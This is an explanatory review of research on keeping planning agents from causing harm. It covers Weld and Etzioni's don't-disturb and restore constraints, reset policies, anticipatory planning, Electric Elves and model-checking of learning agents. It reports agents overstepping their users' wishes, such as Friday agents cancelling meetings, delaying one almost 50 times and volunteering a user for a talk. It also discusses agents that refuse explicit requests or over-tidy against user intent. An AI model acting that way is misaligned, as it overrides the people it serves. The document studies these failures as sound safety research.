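The paper opens with two examples of machines carrying out orders badly. A construction robot told to fill a pothole does so, but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil spill in the traffic. A softbot told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable LaTeX files without first backing them up to tape. Both machines achieve their goals, so a classical planner would accept both plans. The robot could still move the steamroller afterwards, but the softbot cannot recover the files. The paper therefore has a constraint for each kind of case: a restore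 constraint, which applies only at the end of the plan, and a stronger don't-disturb constraint, which applies after every step.

Weld and Etzioni organised the paper around four questions:

1. How should one define harm formally?
2. How can an agent avoid harmful actions without an impractical amount of computation?
3. What should an agent do when its goal conflicts with avoiding harm?
4. When should an agent stop people from harming themselves?

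Weld and Etzioni answered the first three questions with definitions, an algorithm and a ranking, and only sketched an answer to the fourth. They wanted to show the technical problems that Asimov's law raises and persuade other researchers to work on them before autonomous agents came into use. They did not claim to have found the right way to formalise the law.

### The alternatives

One alternative was a utility function, which ranks the possible states of the world. A state in which the thesis survives would rank above one in which it doesn't, and the planner would choose the plan with the best outcome. Weld and Etzioni objected that this could take too much computation, because the planner may have to examine every plan to find the best one instead of stopping at the first that succeeds. They accepted any plan that achieves the goal within the constraints, although constraints are less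 expressive than a utility function.

This objection is not decisive, because a planner could also stop at the first plan whose utility is above some threshold. But somebody would still have to write a function that ranks every state, and a user who mainly wants to keep their files would find it much easier to write one constraint.

Another option was temporal logic, a formal language for describing what is true at different times. The agent would have to prove that each action was harmless before taking it. Weld and Etzioni thought this elegant but computationally intractable. Two existing planners, one of which Weld had helped write, could handle goals about periods of time, but both seemed too slow.

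Weld and Etzioni also considered reactive agents, which respond to situations without planning ahead. An engineer can tune such an agent until it behaves safely, but would have to repeat the work for each new goal and for each user with a different idea of harm. The method is therefore poorly suited to a softbot that accepts almost any request.

### What the constraint forbids

A don't-disturb constraint contains one logical sentence, C, and any variable in the sentence stands for every object. The paper's main example prevents a softbot from deleting files that have no backup:

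dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and isa(f, file) means that *f* exists as a file on the disk. The sentence is true of a file that is on tape, on the disk, or both.

For the formal definition, let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ describe it after the *j*th action of a plan with *n* actions. A substitution θ replaces the variables in C with particular objects, so Cθ is one instance of the constraint, such as the instance for paper.tex. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every *j* from 1 to *n* and every θ,

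if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means that the sentence on the right follows from the description on the left. Every instance that is true at the start must still be true after each action. If a plan leaves the order of some steps open, every order it allows must satisfy the constraint. Weld and Etzioni call an agent safe if it guarantees that it will respect all its don't-disturb constraints.

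The definition always compares the world with the starting state, so it forbids only new violations. Suppose a constraint covers the privacy of all Gore's files, but other users can already read his .plan file. The softbot must not expose any of the private files, but it does not have to protect .plan. The rule has an odd result in another of the paper's examples, where a robot is ordered never to handle a gun. If the robot is already holding one when the order arrives, it may keep holding it, or even put it down and pick it up again.

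Weld and Etzioni had a good reason to use don't-disturb constraints. Earlier researchers had proposed constraints that require a condition to be true throughout some period. Those constraints can contradict each other, and no program can decide in every case whether a set of them is consistent. Don't-disturb constraints can't contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them, as it would Asimov's First Law without the words "through inaction". But doing nothing is sometimes the only safe plan, so the agent may be unable to achieve its goal.

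### Protecting the parts of a sentence

Weld and Etzioni illustrate this consistency with the constraint dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". They write that it forbids the agent to change the truth value of any instance of P, but under their definition every plan satisfies it, including one that changes every instance of P. The "if" part of the definition never applies, because no instance of "P and not P" is true at the start.

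The definition is also worded slightly unclearly. It first uses C for the sentence in the constraint, then adds "for all sentences C". Taken literally, this would protect everything true at the start and so forbid all change.

The example works if the planner protects the two parts separately. Protecting P(x) keeps true instances true, and protecting ¬P(x) keeps false instances false. This is probably what Weld and Etzioni meant, because their complexity analysis puts each constraint in conjunctive normal form, a series of clauses joined by "and" in which each clause is a series of simple statements joined by "or".

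The two readings can lead to different plans. Suppose the protected sentence is "*f* exists and *f* is private", and one file is already public. The whole sentence is false for that file at the start, so a planner that protects only whole sentences could delete the file. A planner that protects each clause would have to keep the file but could leave it public. The backup constraint is a single clause, so it has the same effect under both readings.

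### Testing an action for harm

UCPOP already checks whether a new step threatens a causal link. Weld and Etzioni added a check against the constraints, which the planner makes before it adds any action to the plan. A function called violation(E, C) takes one effect of the action, E, and one constraint sentence, C. It works out when the effect would break the constraint, and has three kinds of result:

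- **False:** the effect can't break the constraint. Compressing a file neither removes it from the disk nor erases its backup, so it passes the backup constraint.
- **True:** the effect always breaks the constraint. This happens when C is just P and the effect makes P false.
- **A condition:** the effect breaks the constraint in some circumstances. If C is P ∨ Q and the effect makes P false, the result is ¬Q, because the constraint then fails only if Q is false too.

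The test takes O(ec) time, so the time grows at most in proportion to *e* times *c*, where *e* is the number of simple statements in the action's effects and *c* is the number in the constraint after the planner has put it in conjunctive normal form. An action with 20 effects and a constraint with ten statements would need roughly 200 comparisons. Converting a complicated constraint can make it much longer, but the constraints in the paper are short.

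Planners often postpone decisions, for example by adding "delete some file *f*" before choosing *f*. The test may then report a danger that the final choice would avoid. Plans remain safe, but the planner may miss a plan that would have worked. Weld and Etzioni believed that fixing this could make the test take exponential time in the worst case.

### Four ways to repair a plan

If the result is anything other than False, the planner must make one of four repairs:

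- **Disavow:** if the effect was already true at the start, the planner treats it as harmless and adds the action.
- **Confront:** if the effect is conditional, "when S, then E", the planner adds the action along with a subgoal that S be false when the action runs.
- **Evade:** if the test returned a condition R, the planner makes sure that R is false after the action. It uses regression to work out what must be true beforehand.
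- **Refuse:** the planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to reach the subgoal.

Promotion and demotion, the usual remedies for a threatened causal link, cannot resolve a threat to a don't-disturb constraint. They move a step outside the period in which it could do damage, but the constraint covers the entire plan.

Confrontation solves the thesis problem. Suppose the user has set the constraint dont-disturb(readable(f)) and asks only for the new text to be named thesis.txt. The planner can't disavow the loss of the old text, because that text was readable at the start. But it can confront the effect by moving the old text to backup.txt first, which gives the same two-step plan as before. The user no longer has to mention the old text in the goal.

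### Freeing disk space safely

Weld and Etzioni applied the repairs to their disk example, using the backup constraint. The softbot considers the command rm paper.tex, which makes isa(paper.tex, file) false. The test returns ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex), so deleting the file is harmful if it has no copy on tape.

The planner can't disavow the effect, because the file exists at the start. It can't confront the effect, because rm deletes the file unconditionally. Its remaining options are evasion and refusal.

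To evade the harm, the planner needs a copy of paper.tex to be on tape after the deletion. Deleting the file from the disk does not change the tape, so regression shows that the copy must already be there before the deletion. The planner therefore adds a step that archives the file first.

If no tape is available, the planner rejects `rm paper.tex` and tries something else, such as compressing large files. It could not delete even a useless core dump, because this constraint covers every file. The softbot refuses the user's order only if it runs out of alternatives.

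The planner also tests the archiving step. Suppose writing to the tape would erase the only copy of an old thesis. The constraint forbids this, so the softbot would have to copy the thesis back to the disk first or use another tape.

All this requires an accurate description of archiving. The paper's main example therefore relied on copying, which the softbot's languages never described well.

### A gap in the first repair

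Disavowal, as the paper words it, can let a forbidden plan through. Suppose the tape is blank at the start, and the user wants the softbot to free disk space and leave the tape blank. The planner could archive paper.tex to the tape, delete it from the disk and then erase the tape, destroying both copies. Erasing the tape makes written.to.tape(paper.tex) false, but it was already false at the start, so the planner may disavow the effect. The definition still forbids the plan, because the constraint was true of paper.tex at the start and is false at the end.

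A better rule would allow disavowal only if the relevant instance of the constraint was already false at the start. The change makes no difference when the constraint is a single statement, such as readable(f), but it matters for the backup constraint, because either copy can make it true. Weld and Etzioni used the better rule in their procedure for restore constraints, so the gap would have been easy to close.

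### Which rule wins

Weld and Etzioni ranked don't-disturb constraints above the goal, and the goal above restore constraints. A softbot therefore refuses an order to free disk space if the only way is to delete valuable LaTeX files, but it will carry out an order even if it must leave a previously compressed file uncompressed. The first two priorities match Asimov's laws, but the third is tidiness instead of self-preservation.

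The ranking applies even to explicit requests. If the user asks the softbot to delete paper.tex and the backup constraint applies, the softbot must archive the file first or refuse. That is useful if the user has forgotten that the file has no backup, but annoying if they know and don't care.

The Unix Consultant, which Weld and Etzioni credit as a precursor, handled the same request with a warning. In an example from *The Berkeley UNIX Consultant Project* (Wilensky, Chin and colleagues, 1988), a user asks how to free disk space, and the program suggests rm but warns that the user can't recover the removed files. Its planner stored a list of "concerns", common ways for a plan to fail or to threaten something the user values. It ignored minor concerns, turned moderate ones into warnings and rejected a plan if a concern was serious enough. The designers thought a warning about lost files would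 probably be inappropriate if the user had asked to delete a file.

This graded system allows more judgement than a constraint that always takes priority. But a softbot runs its own commands, and a warning helps only if someone reads it before the command runs.

Strict priority can also give a bad result when the stakes are very unequal. A softbot would refuse to delete one trivial file without a backup even if the full disk were about to stop everyone's work. Weld and Etzioni listed this as an open problem and asked whether an agent could handle trade-offs without computationally demanding methods from decision theory.

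Researchers still build planning agents with built-in directives that can override a user's task. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) describes two versions. One stops when it finds that it has violated a directive, and the other adapts its behaviour. The 1994 planner makes a similar choice between refusing and evading, but it does so before carrying out any part of the plan.

### Protecting people from themselves

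The fourth question is about vigilance, Weld and Etzioni's term for an agent preventing people from harming themselves. Simple forms already existed. Many programs asked users to confirm that they wanted to delete all their files, and Etzioni and Weld mention that the Macintosh would not reformat its own startup disk.

Weld and Etzioni suggested adding a second argument to each constraint to specify whose actions it covers. With the argument *self*, the constraint would work as before. With *Sam*, the agent would try to stop Sam from violating don't-disturb constraints and would tidy up after him. With *everyone*, it would do this for all users.

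They gave several reasons to doubt the idea. The agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do, so it may undo changes they want. It also can't easily tell when someone has finished. If Sam uncompresses a file to read it, for example, a vigilant softbot might compress it again while he is still reading. They expected users to find this "extremely annoying". And because the agent has incomplete information, it might neglect useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers.

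Vigilance would also remove the guarantee that constraints are consistent. That guarantee holds only because an agent can satisfy every constraint by doing nothing. Once the agent is responsible for Sam's actions, doing nothing may violate a constraint.

### What the constraints miss

A don't-disturb constraint protects only conditions that someone has written down. One line can cover every file, so the user doesn't have to name each file in each instruction. But a user who thinks only about deletion may forget about privacy, or about a program that must keep running. The paper gives no method for finding such omissions.

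The meaning of each condition matters too. Suppose a softbot has recorded that paper.tex is on tape, but the tape holds last month's version. The constraint permits the softbot to delete the current version, and the user loses a month's work. To prevent this, written.to.tape would have to mean that the latest version is on tape, and the description of every editing command would have to include making the condition false as an effect.

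Missing effects cause a similar problem. Weld and Etzioni did not let the planner infer indirect consequences from general rules, so each action's description had to list every change the action could cause. Suppose a constraint requires a paper to stay printable, and the paper needs a separate picture file. Deleting the picture makes the paper unprintable, but if the description of rm omits that effect, the test returns False and the planner deletes the picture.

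Such gaps are easier to control in hand-written models, because the same person often writes both the model and the goal. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise note in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that this keeps the two consistent, so that the goal specifies exactly which parts of the modelled state should and should not change. But a softbot's users write goals for a model that somebody else built.

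Files created after the start are also unprotected. If a file did not exist in W₀ and was not on tape, the backup constraint was false for it, so the agent may delete it. This is often sensible because it lets a softbot remove its own temporary files. The starting state is reset with each new command, so a file made during one order is protected during the next. But Rodney could accept orders that lasted indefinitely. If such an order began in January and the softbot never updated its starting state, a file a colleague created in March would be unprotected in June.

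Finally, some harm comes from using up resources that the task does need. Weld and Etzioni's example is an omelette, which can't be made without breaking eggs but shouldn't take the whole box. They proposed a *min-consume* constraint for valuable resources, but saw that it would bring back the problem they had tried to avoid, because the planner might have to compare every plan to find the one that uses the fewest eggs.

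### How well it would have worked

The paper supports its method with definitions, worked examples and an analysis of the computation required, but it reports no measured experiments. Etzioni and Weld described these ideas as unimplemented that July. The analysis makes clear how much computation a single test takes, but not how the tests affect the whole search. Refusing actions leaves the planner with fewer options to explore, which may save time. It may also force the planner to search much deeper for a safe plan or, if none exists, to search forever without returning a refusal to the user.

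Weld and Etzioni pointed out that safe planning can be turned into ordinary planning. One way is to list every protected instance that is true at the start and give each action an extra precondition that it leave those instances true. Any planner that can handle such preconditions will then produce only safe plans, so the method does not depend on UCPOP.

A version of the constraint soon appeared in a shared planning language. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) is the manual for the language used in that year's planning competition, and Weld was on the competition committee. The manual includes the backup constraint and the rule about new violations, and refers readers to the 1994 paper for details. But it requires a plan to satisfy the constraint only at the end. A softbot could therefore make a private file public for an hour, as long as it made the file private again before the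 plan ended. Under the 1994 definition, making the file public would already be a violation.

Weld and Etzioni thought the most important open question was how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information. Their definition protects an instance only if it follows from the agent's description of the starting state. A classical planner has a complete description, so it protects every file. A softbot that has not yet listed a directory has no description of the files inside, so the unchanged definition does not protect them. The softbot could delete everything in that directory with a single command without violating the constraint.

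## Restore constraints: leaving things as they were found

People compress old files to save space, and a program usually has to uncompress a file before it can print or search it. A don't-disturb constraint on compressed files would forbid that step, although it does no harm if the softbot compresses the file again afterwards. Weld and Etzioni introduced restore constraints for such cases. Their household examples were hanging up phones, closing drawers and putting utensils back. For files, the constraint is:

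restore(compressed(f))

### The definition

W₀ again describes the world at the start, Wₙ describes it after the last action, and G is the goal. A plan satisfies restore(C) with respect to G if, for every substitution θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then (Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ)

A restore constraint requires every instance of its condition that is true at the start to be true again at the end, unless the goal logically requires that instance to be false. An agent is tidy if it guarantees this for all its restore constraints.

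A restore constraint, like a don't-disturb constraint, is defined relative to the starting state, so the softbot need not compress a file that somebody else left uncompressed. But the constraint applies only at the end of the plan, so the softbot may leave a hundred files uncompressed while it works.

The two kinds of constraint also differ in how they treat the goal. If the user orders the softbot to uncompress paper.tex, the goal implies ¬compressed(paper.tex), so the restore constraint exempts that file but still covers all the others.

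Weld and Etzioni rank goals above tidiness, but the formula exempts only changes that the goal itself implies. Suppose the user wants a printout of paper.tex, which is compressed, and the softbot can uncompress the file but can't compress it again. The goal printed(paper.tex) does not imply that the file must end up uncompressed, so the plan violates the constraint. The softbot prints the file anyway because the goal takes priority over tidiness.

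### Planning first and cleaning up second

Weld and Etzioni's algorithm has two phases. In phase one the planner looks for a safe plan that achieves the goal, and ignores tidiness completely. In phase two it goes through the plan's actions and compares each effect with each restore constraint, using the same violation test as before. Whenever the test returns anything other than False, the planner does one of three things:

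- If the effect concerns one instance that was already false at the start, it does nothing.
- If the effect concerns one instance that was true at the start, it adds that instance to the plan as a cleanup goal.
- If the effect covers many objects, it adds a cleanup goal for each instance that was true at the start.

Suppose paper.tex is compressed and the user asks for a printout. Phase one produces two steps, uncompress and print. In phase two, the test shows that uncompressing makes compressed(paper.tex) false. Because that fact was true at the start, it becomes a cleanup goal, and the planner adds a step to compress the file. Compressing the file before it is printed would threaten the causal link between uncompressing and printing, so the planner uses promotion to put the new step last. The final plan is uncompress, print, compress.

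Cleaning can make a new mess, as when wiping a kitchen counter drops crumbs on a clean floor. The planner therefore tests the cleanup steps too, and can either add a step to sweep the floor or prevent the problem by catching the crumbs. If it runs out of ways to achieve one cleanup goal, it abandons that goal and tries the next.

### A mess that phase two cannot clean

The algorithm can miss a tidy plan. Weld and Etzioni describe a goal that the planner can achieve safely with either of two actions, Ax or Ay. Only Ax makes a mess, and no other action can clean it up. Phase one ignores tidiness, so it may choose Ax. Phase two can only add steps to the plan, so it can't replace Ax with Ay.

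On Unix, for example, a softbot can show the text of a compressed file by running uncompress, which replaces the file with an uncompressed version, or zcat, which displays the text and leaves the file unchanged. If the softbot chooses uncompress in phase one and has no description of the compress command, it can't restore the compressed file.

The planner could go back and change its phase one choices whenever cleanup fails, but it might then have to search every safe way of achieving the goal. Trying actions with known inverses first would require less search, but would only partly solve the problem.

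Weld and Etzioni reported that the problem had not come up in the cases they investigated. One of the two reasons they gave was that most actions in software and kitchens are reversible. For example, compressing a file undoes uncompressing it, and a few steps will clean up most kitchen messes. They did not give the planner a way to test this in advance, but later researchers worked on one.

The other reason was a conjecture that cleanup goals rarely interfere with one another. Goals are serializable if the planner can achieve them one at a time, in some order, without undoing earlier progress. They are trivially serializable if every order works. Printing a file and recompressing it are serializable because the planner can print first. Weld and Etzioni expected the cleanup goals to be trivially serializable once the main goal was complete.

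A nearly full disk is a possible exception. Compressing a file takes temporary space, so the softbot may have to compress a small file first to make room for a large one.

When both conditions hold, the extra work grows only in proportion to the length of the original plan. But when a cleanup goal is impossible, the planner may search forever, because it gives up on a goal only after trying every option.

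### Environments that are easy to keep tidy

People deliberately make things easy to restore. They install dishwashers in kitchens, and programmers write commands that reverse other commands. Weld and Etzioni took this point from Kristian Hammond and his colleagues, and credited the group's brief mention of "clean up plans" as a precursor of restore.

In *Learning and Enforcement* (1990), Hammond considered an agent that imposes order on its surroundings to make its planning and learning more effective. Hammond and Converse argued in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity* (1991) that an agent working in one place for a long time can create and maintain useful regularities as well as discover them. They developed the idea with Grass in *The stabilization of environments* (1995).

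Stabilising an environment is different from restoring it. If a hammer is on the floor when a robot starts work, a restore constraint on the hammer's position would require the robot to put it back on the floor. A robot that stabilises its workshop would put the hammer in the toolbox, so it could find the hammer next time.

In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill used a simulated cook called Toast to show how much planning such habits can save. Toast keeps no plan in memory. It picks a food that is already cooking, looks up the next action and chooses the tools, cleaning any that are dirty. In one run it made an omelette, pancakes and toast, then washed the pans, bowls and utensils and turned off the burners.

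This works because most tools are resettable. Washing makes a dirty whisk clean again, whatever the cook used it for. Agre and Horswill contrast tools with materials, which change in one direction only. An egg, for example, goes from fresh to broken to beaten to cooked.

### Resources that the task uses up

Restore constraints work for the whisk but not for the eggs, because a broken egg can't be repaired. Suppose a user sets restore(unbroken(e)) for every egg and asks for an omelette. In phase two, the planner adds a cleanup goal for each broken egg, fails to achieve any of them and abandons them all. It would do the same whether the plan broke three eggs or twelve, so the constraint does nothing to limit waste. A don't-disturb constraint would rule out the omelette, because it forbids breaking any eggs.

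Compressing the file again after printing does not restore the paper and toner used. Weld and Etzioni proposed min-consume for such cases, but enforcing it could require comparing every plan. They hoped existing research on resources in planning would offer a better way. A fixed budget, such as four eggs, would be much easier to check, but someone would have to choose a sensible number for each task.

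### Learning to reset

Reinforcement learning gave researchers another reason to want agents that clean up after themselves. The agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and usually needs many attempts from similar starting positions. When the agent is a real robot, a person often has to put everything back between attempts.

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies, or rules for choosing actions, together. The forward policy learns the task, and the reset policy learns to return to a starting state.

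The reset policy can also block actions. Before the agent takes an action *a* in a state *s*, it estimates Q_reset(s, a), the reset policy's expected future reward after that action. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, this is roughly the probability of resetting successfully. When the estimate is below a threshold, the agent does not take the action and the reset policy takes over. If the reset policy still fails after a set number of attempts, the agent requests a manual reset.

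Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 in a small grid world cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to learn the task. In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a puck, the method eventually matched the reward of ordinary training with half as many manual resets. With a simulated running robot that could fall off a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many resets as ordinary training and earned a substantially higher reward.

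The veto addresses the problem of Ax and Ay because the agent considers cleanup before acting. But the agent has to learn which actions are irreversible, and early in training it still makes mistakes that need a manual reset. These mistakes are acceptable in a simulator, where Eysenbach and colleagues ran these experiments, but not when the agent is working on a user's only copies of files.

The reset policy also undoes the task itself. In one experiment, the agent learned to catch a ball in a cup, then had to get the ball out again for more practice. A softbot that did the same after printing a paper for its user would destroy the printout. Under Weld and Etzioni's definition, a softbot does not have to undo anything the goal explicitly requires.

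### Preparing for the next task

The starting state is not always the most useful one to leave behind. Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023), in *Anticipatory Planning*, considered a household robot that receives one task at a time. Told to clear a plate from the dining table, an ordinary planner moves it to the nearby desk, which blocks the desk and makes it harder to wash the plate later. Their planner chooses the final state s′ that minimises

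V(s₀, s′) + Σ P(τ) V(s′, τ)

V(s₀, s′) is the cost of reaching s′ from the current state s₀. The sum is the expected cost of the next task, with each possible task τ weighted by its probability P(τ). Suppose moving the plate to the desk costs 10 and leaves an expected future cost of 30, while moving it to the sink costs 14 and leaves 22. The planner chooses the sink because its total is 36, compared with 40 for the desk.

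Calculating the sum exactly can require solving hundreds of planning problems, so Dhakal and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it. In a simulated world of blocks, the method reduced total cost by 5%. The reduction was 11% when the robot could also prepare the room before receiving any task.

Preparation can help much more when the initial layout is bad. *Anticipatory Task and Motion Planning* (2024) describes a ten-task trial in which a robot had to reach objects that blocked one another. Rearranging them in advance cut the cost of the later tasks by 92%. This was a single example, and in another trial, with objects in a cabinet, the benefit shrank as the robot worked through its tasks. Talukder, Arnob and Stein's *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (2024) applied the approach to larger simulated homes, where the robot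 could prepare by changing the state of objects as well as moving them.

A robot that considers only its own future tasks may still leave a mess for others. Talukder, Phillips and Stein (2026), in *Courteous Anticipation*, therefore added up the expected costs for every robot in a shared space, using a separate estimator for each. They tested this in a simulated restaurant with a cook, a server and a cleaner. Only the cleaner could wash dishes, and a robot that needed help from an idle one paid a penalty of 100 seconds. The table gives the average cost per task in seconds:

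| Robots present | Current task only | Plus own future tasks | Plus everyone's future tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and cleaner | 377 | 324 | 318 |
| Cleaner and server | 290 | 277 | 269 |
| Cook and server | 601 | 532 | 507 |
| All three | 377 | 321 | 299 |

With all three robots, considering everyone's tasks saved 20.5% compared with ordinary planning. Most of that saving came from each robot considering its own future, and courtesy saved a further 6.7%. In a two-robot home, the total saving was 10.4%. Courtesy made almost no difference in the restaurant when help was free.

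The researchers also added an idle cleaner to the cook and server. After every two tasks, the cleaner could spend up to 100 seconds preparing the restaurant, and the average time per task fell from 507 to 263 seconds.

A restore constraint would not produce all of the courteous cleaner's behaviour. When told to clear a dirty bowl from a table, the cleaner washes it and leaves it at the sink, out of everyone's way. A constraint to keep the counter clear would stop the cleaner from leaving the bowl on the counter, but would not require it to wash a bowl that was dirty at the start.

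Anticipatory planning needs more information. The designers must know which tasks are likely and how much they cost, and the planner gives no weight to anyone they leave out. Talukder and colleagues also assumed that robots act one at a time and that nothing else changes the environment.

### When restoring does harm

Suppose a softbot uncompresses a data file for a long search, and a colleague then starts a program that reads the uncompressed version. When the softbot compresses the file again, the colleague's program fails. The definition doesn't rule this out, because it compares the file only with its condition at the start. The problem never arises under the classical assumptions, because they exclude anyone else acting while the softbot is working.

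Weld and Etzioni worried that a vigilant agent would tidy up too early, but a merely tidy agent can also do this to its own user. If the user asks it to find an old message, it may decompress the mail archive for the search, then compress it again just as the user goes to read the message. The goal was only to find the message, so it does not exempt the archive from being restored.

Putting objects away can also destroy information. Agre and Horswill point out that people use the positions of objects as a kind of memory, for example by leaving something by the door to take to work. A robot that returned everything to its usual place would erase the reminder. If the object was already by the door when the robot started, a restore constraint is safer, because the robot has to reverse only its own changes.

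Restore constraints also work in only one direction. Under restore(compressed(f)), a softbot that compresses a file does not have to uncompress it afterwards, so it can leave some things better than it found them. Later methods that penalise any difference from a baseline can discourage such improvements.

A softbot could reduce the remaining risk by checking whether anyone else has used a file since the softbot changed it and, if so, asking before changing it back. This check would detect the colleague's program if it had already opened the file, but not if the colleague planned to run it that evening.

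## Replies to the call: uncertain and learning agents, 2000 to 2001

Weld and Etzioni's 1994 definitions don't account for uncertainty, such as a softbot not knowing what a colleague will do this evening, or for agents that change their plans through learning. Two replies addressed these cases. In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, Pynadath and Tambe (2001) let people set constraints for agents that act under uncertainty. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) considered agents that alter their own plans.

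### Cancelled meetings

Pynadath and Tambe worked on Electric Elves, a system that handled daily chores for a research group at the University of Southern California. Each member had a personal agent named Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a talk, order lunch and post the user's location on a web page.

The group used the term "adjustable autonomy" for an agent's ability to hand a decision to a person and take it back. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe how their first attempt at it failed. Friday learned two sets of rules from its user's past choices, one for picking an action and one for deciding whether to ask the user first. If the user didn't answer, Friday waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted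 alone. Several serious errors followed:

- Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- Another agent delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

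The agent that kept delaying the meeting was correctly applying a rule it had learned. The rule left out the inconvenience to everyone else, much as a classical goal leaves out the old thesis.

### Deciding when to ask

The researchers replaced the rules with a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, and a probability M(s, a, s′) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state s′. The solution is a policy that covers every state the agent might reach. A method called value iteration finds the best policy by repeatedly updating the expected reward U of each state:

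U(s) = R(s) + maxₐ [R(s, a) + Σ M(s, a, s′) U(s′)]

For each meeting, Friday's model had 2,800 states. Each state recorded details such as the time left, the user's location and whether the user had replied. Friday could ask the user, wait, delay or cancel the meeting, or announce whether the user would attend. It earned reward when the meeting took place, and more if its user was there. It lost reward for rescheduling the meeting, interrupting the user or keeping people waiting. A fourth delay carried an infinite penalty.

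Scerri and colleagues calculated the value of different approaches for a small meeting when the user was in the office. Deciding immediately scored 14.8, asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277, and asking but eventually taking the decision back scored 41.9. A fixed five-minute limit works well when the agent's judgement is about as good as the user's, but badly when the user's is much better. In that case, Friday could now delay the meeting to give the user more time to answer.

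### Four kinds of constraint

Users often knew things that the designers didn't, for example that they would always answer a question at their desk. Few could have expressed this as probabilities and rewards, and Friday might have needed many interactions to learn it. The researchers therefore gave users a form for stating four kinds of constraint:

- **Forbidden state:** the agent must never reach it. Some users forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime.
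- **Forbidden action:** the agent must never take a certain action in a certain state. Some users forbade every action except asking in particular situations.
- **Required state:** the agent must eventually reach it.
- **Required action:** the agent must eventually reach a certain state and take a certain action there.

"Never" means with probability 0, and "eventually" means with probability 1. The agent must also avoid any action that might lead to a state where every option breaks a rule.

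To enforce this, the algorithm replaces the single number U with a triple ⟨F, N, U⟩. F is true if the policy might break a forbidding constraint, and N is the set of requirements the policy is certain to meet. An action makes F true if the action or the current state is forbidden, or if F is true for any possible next state. A requirement belongs to N if the agent meets it now or it belongs to N for every possible next state. The algorithm compares actions lexicographically, first on F, then on N and finally on U.

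Suppose a user forbids meetings at noon and requires Friday to ask before an 11:30 meeting. With invented rewards, Friday's options might be:

| Action | Might break a prohibition (F) | Requirements met (N) | Expected reward (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the meeting by 30 minutes | Yes | None | 9 |
| Announce that the user won't attend | No | None | 5 |
| Ask the user | No | Ask | 2 |

Friday asks, although that option has the lowest expected reward.

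Scerri and colleagues proved that an agent following the resulting policy has no chance of breaking a prohibition if F is false in its starting state, and some chance if F is true. They proved a similar result for requirements, but they interpreted "eventually" strictly. If Friday could loop indefinitely before meeting a requirement, the algorithm counts the requirement as unmet, even if the chance of looping forever is zero.

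The guarantee depends on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. A designer can therefore misjudge the probabilities without weakening it, provided that the model gives every real possibility a nonzero probability. But the guarantee is also very strict, since a one-in-a-million risk rules out an action just as certain harm would. Other researchers were already planning for every outcome without using probabilities.

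The method works less well when Friday can't avoid all risk, because F is then true for every option and the algorithm doesn't record how likely a violation is or how many constraints are at stake. It could choose a near-certain violation over a remote one because the expected reward is higher. Friday can't safely fall back on doing nothing, because waiting also has consequences.

A related problem arises if a person schedules a meeting for noon, because the starting state is then already forbidden. F is true whatever Friday does, so it no longer separates good options from bad ones. A don't-disturb constraint avoids this because it forbids only new violations.

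### Results from daily use

Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were late or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of these changes without asking. None of the earlier serious errors recurred after the researchers introduced the decision process. The remaining mistakes were typically minor, such as asking the user a few minutes too early.

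This is good evidence for the decision process but little evidence about the constraints, because the reward function already discouraged the old errors. For example, it penalized a wrong cancellation heavily and penalized one long delay less than many short ones.

The researchers measured the constraints' effect on computation separately, by combining ten constraints from all the users. In a model with 2,760 states, these eliminated 1,180 states and reduced the average number of options in each remaining state from 3.3 to 2.5. Because the algorithm had fewer options to evaluate, computing a policy took 28% less time, and 53% less in a larger model with 4,400 states.

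### Checking a plan that learns

Engineers can check an agent's plan before release, but a learning agent may change the plan afterwards. Gordon, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, wanted such an agent to check its new plan quickly enough to keep working. She considered Asimov's First Law too general to test and replaced it with specific properties such as "Never delete a user's file".

In Gordon's system, a plan is a finite-state automaton, a set of states joined by arrows. The label on each arrow lists the actions that move the agent along it. Her example has a rover that collects samples on a distant planet, a second rover that carries them to a lander, and the lander, which also sends data to Earth. Each machine has its own small automaton, and a combined automaton has one state for every combination of their states.

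An automaton allows a set of endless action sequences, and it satisfies a property if every one of those sequences does. Gordon concentrated on two kinds of property:

- **Invariance**, written □¬p, means that *p* never happens. For example, the second rover must never deliver samples while the lander is transmitting.
- **Response**, written □(p → ◇q), means that whenever *p* happens, *q* happens eventually. For example, if the first rover delivers samples, the lander must eventually receive some.

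A program called a model checker tests these properties by exhaustive search. For invariance, it follows every arrow reachable from the starting states and reports any that permits *p*. For response, it combines the plan with a second automaton that accepts only violations, then looks for a loop that the agents could repeat forever without *q*. Gordon's model checker confirmed that the rovers and lander satisfy both example properties. But the search grows quickly with the number of agents. For example, three automata with 45 states each have 91,125 combined states.

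### Changes that need no new check

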